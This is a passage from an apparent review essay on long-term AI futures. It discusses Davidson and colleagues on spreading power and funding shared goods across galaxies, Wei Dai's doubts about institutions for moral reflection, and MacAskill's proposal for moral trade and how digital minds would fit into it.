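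The example shows why spreading power widely could matter. If one person owned all million galaxies, copies would be worth a billion units to the owner and the shared good only a million, so the owner would make nothing but copies. With 500 equal owners, each would have 2,000 galaxies and could get two million units from copies, still more than the million they would get if all the galaxies went to the shared good. An agreement to produce the shared good benefits everyone only if there are more than a thousand owners. Davidson and colleagues think people might plausibly prefer their private aims by a factor of thousands or millions, perhaps even billions, so it could be worth spreading power among that many people.

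Spreading power is not enough, because those who hold it must also resist the temptation to let others pay for shared goods. Governments have usually solved this problem by taxing everyone. Davidson and colleagues therefore favour widely shared power under a government that can collect taxes for the goods people vote for, and they argue against a future divided into millions of independent states. They had hoped that AI would make voluntary contracts work instead, but found the problem surprisingly hard to escape. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about a shared good, which would leave them no reason to pay for it.

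They also discuss cooperation without a contract. If the universe is large enough, it may contain vast numbers of beings who make decisions much as we do. According to evidential decision theory, people should treat their own choices as evidence about what such beings will choose. Even a dictator might then prefer the shared good, because choosing it would be evidence that many others were choosing it too. This kind of cooperation is less reliable than taxation because it depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. But it is an unusual case in which philosophical progress could make up for badly distributed power.

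The results also depend on people's preferences. Some people seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, even when they learn that their money goes further. An agreement that made the shared good cheaper wouldn't change how much they spent on it. In other cases, spreading power can do harm. Suppose everyone would be satisfied with one galaxy of copies. A single owner of a million galaxies would then use 999,999 of them for the shared good, while a million owners who couldn't coordinate would use all of theirs for copies.

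The shared goods might not be very good either. Voters might agree to leave most of space as a nature reserve, or to punish wrongdoers far too harshly. They might also prefer to cooperate with people like themselves. If a nationalist values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone, a pact with a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much to them as a pact with all ten billion people. And if only humans take part, they may fund happy human-like minds even when other minds could benefit more from the same resources. Moral public goods require less generosity than one might expect, but people still need to share some good values.

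### How much philosophy do the institutions themselves require?

Wei Dai doubts that a society can design good institutions for reflection without first solving much harder problems. His comment on MacAskill's essay focused on two parts of the description of viatopia: helping people reflect on their values and organising debate so that better arguments win. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks most people lack both the mental ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI will probably make this worse or not help enough. He would want at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone came to accept the same way of reasoning about values.

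Dai also thinks morality is largely a competition for status. People adopt moral views partly to impress others, but they would lose status by admitting it. An institution for moral debate may therefore reward people for impressing their allies, and its members will find it hard to discuss the problem openly. He asked whether anyone had other ideas for overcoming these difficulties.

His standard may be too high. People don't need a complete theory of evidence to know that judges shouldn't take bribes, and people who disagree about ethics can agree to forbid censorship and protect critics. Rules like these remove some of the reasons bad arguments win, though they don't guarantee that the best one will. They are less helpful against persuasive AI, because people would first have to agree on how to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

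Moral trade avoids part of Dai's objection, since traders only have to know what they want and nobody has to judge whose arguments are best. But it can only serve values that somebody already holds. People who haven't reflected may also trade away things they would later badly wish they had kept.

Trade also needs an initial division of resources. In one of the interviews that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill suggested dividing the universe equally among the ten billion people alive and letting them trade from there. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, each person would get two. Farmed animals and digital minds would get none, so they would depend on owners who happened to care about them. If digital minds also got equal shares, a company could claim most of the universe by making a trillion loyal copies of one program.

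The founders could leave many questions open, including what makes a life go well and how many people there should be. They could also let new members join later, as many countries did when they extended the vote. But the existing owners would have to agree to give up part of their shares, and some of the galaxies might already be in use. Until it was admitted, a digital mind with no legal standing could not vote, own anything to trade, or go to court if someone threatened to torture it to extort money from a person who cared about it.
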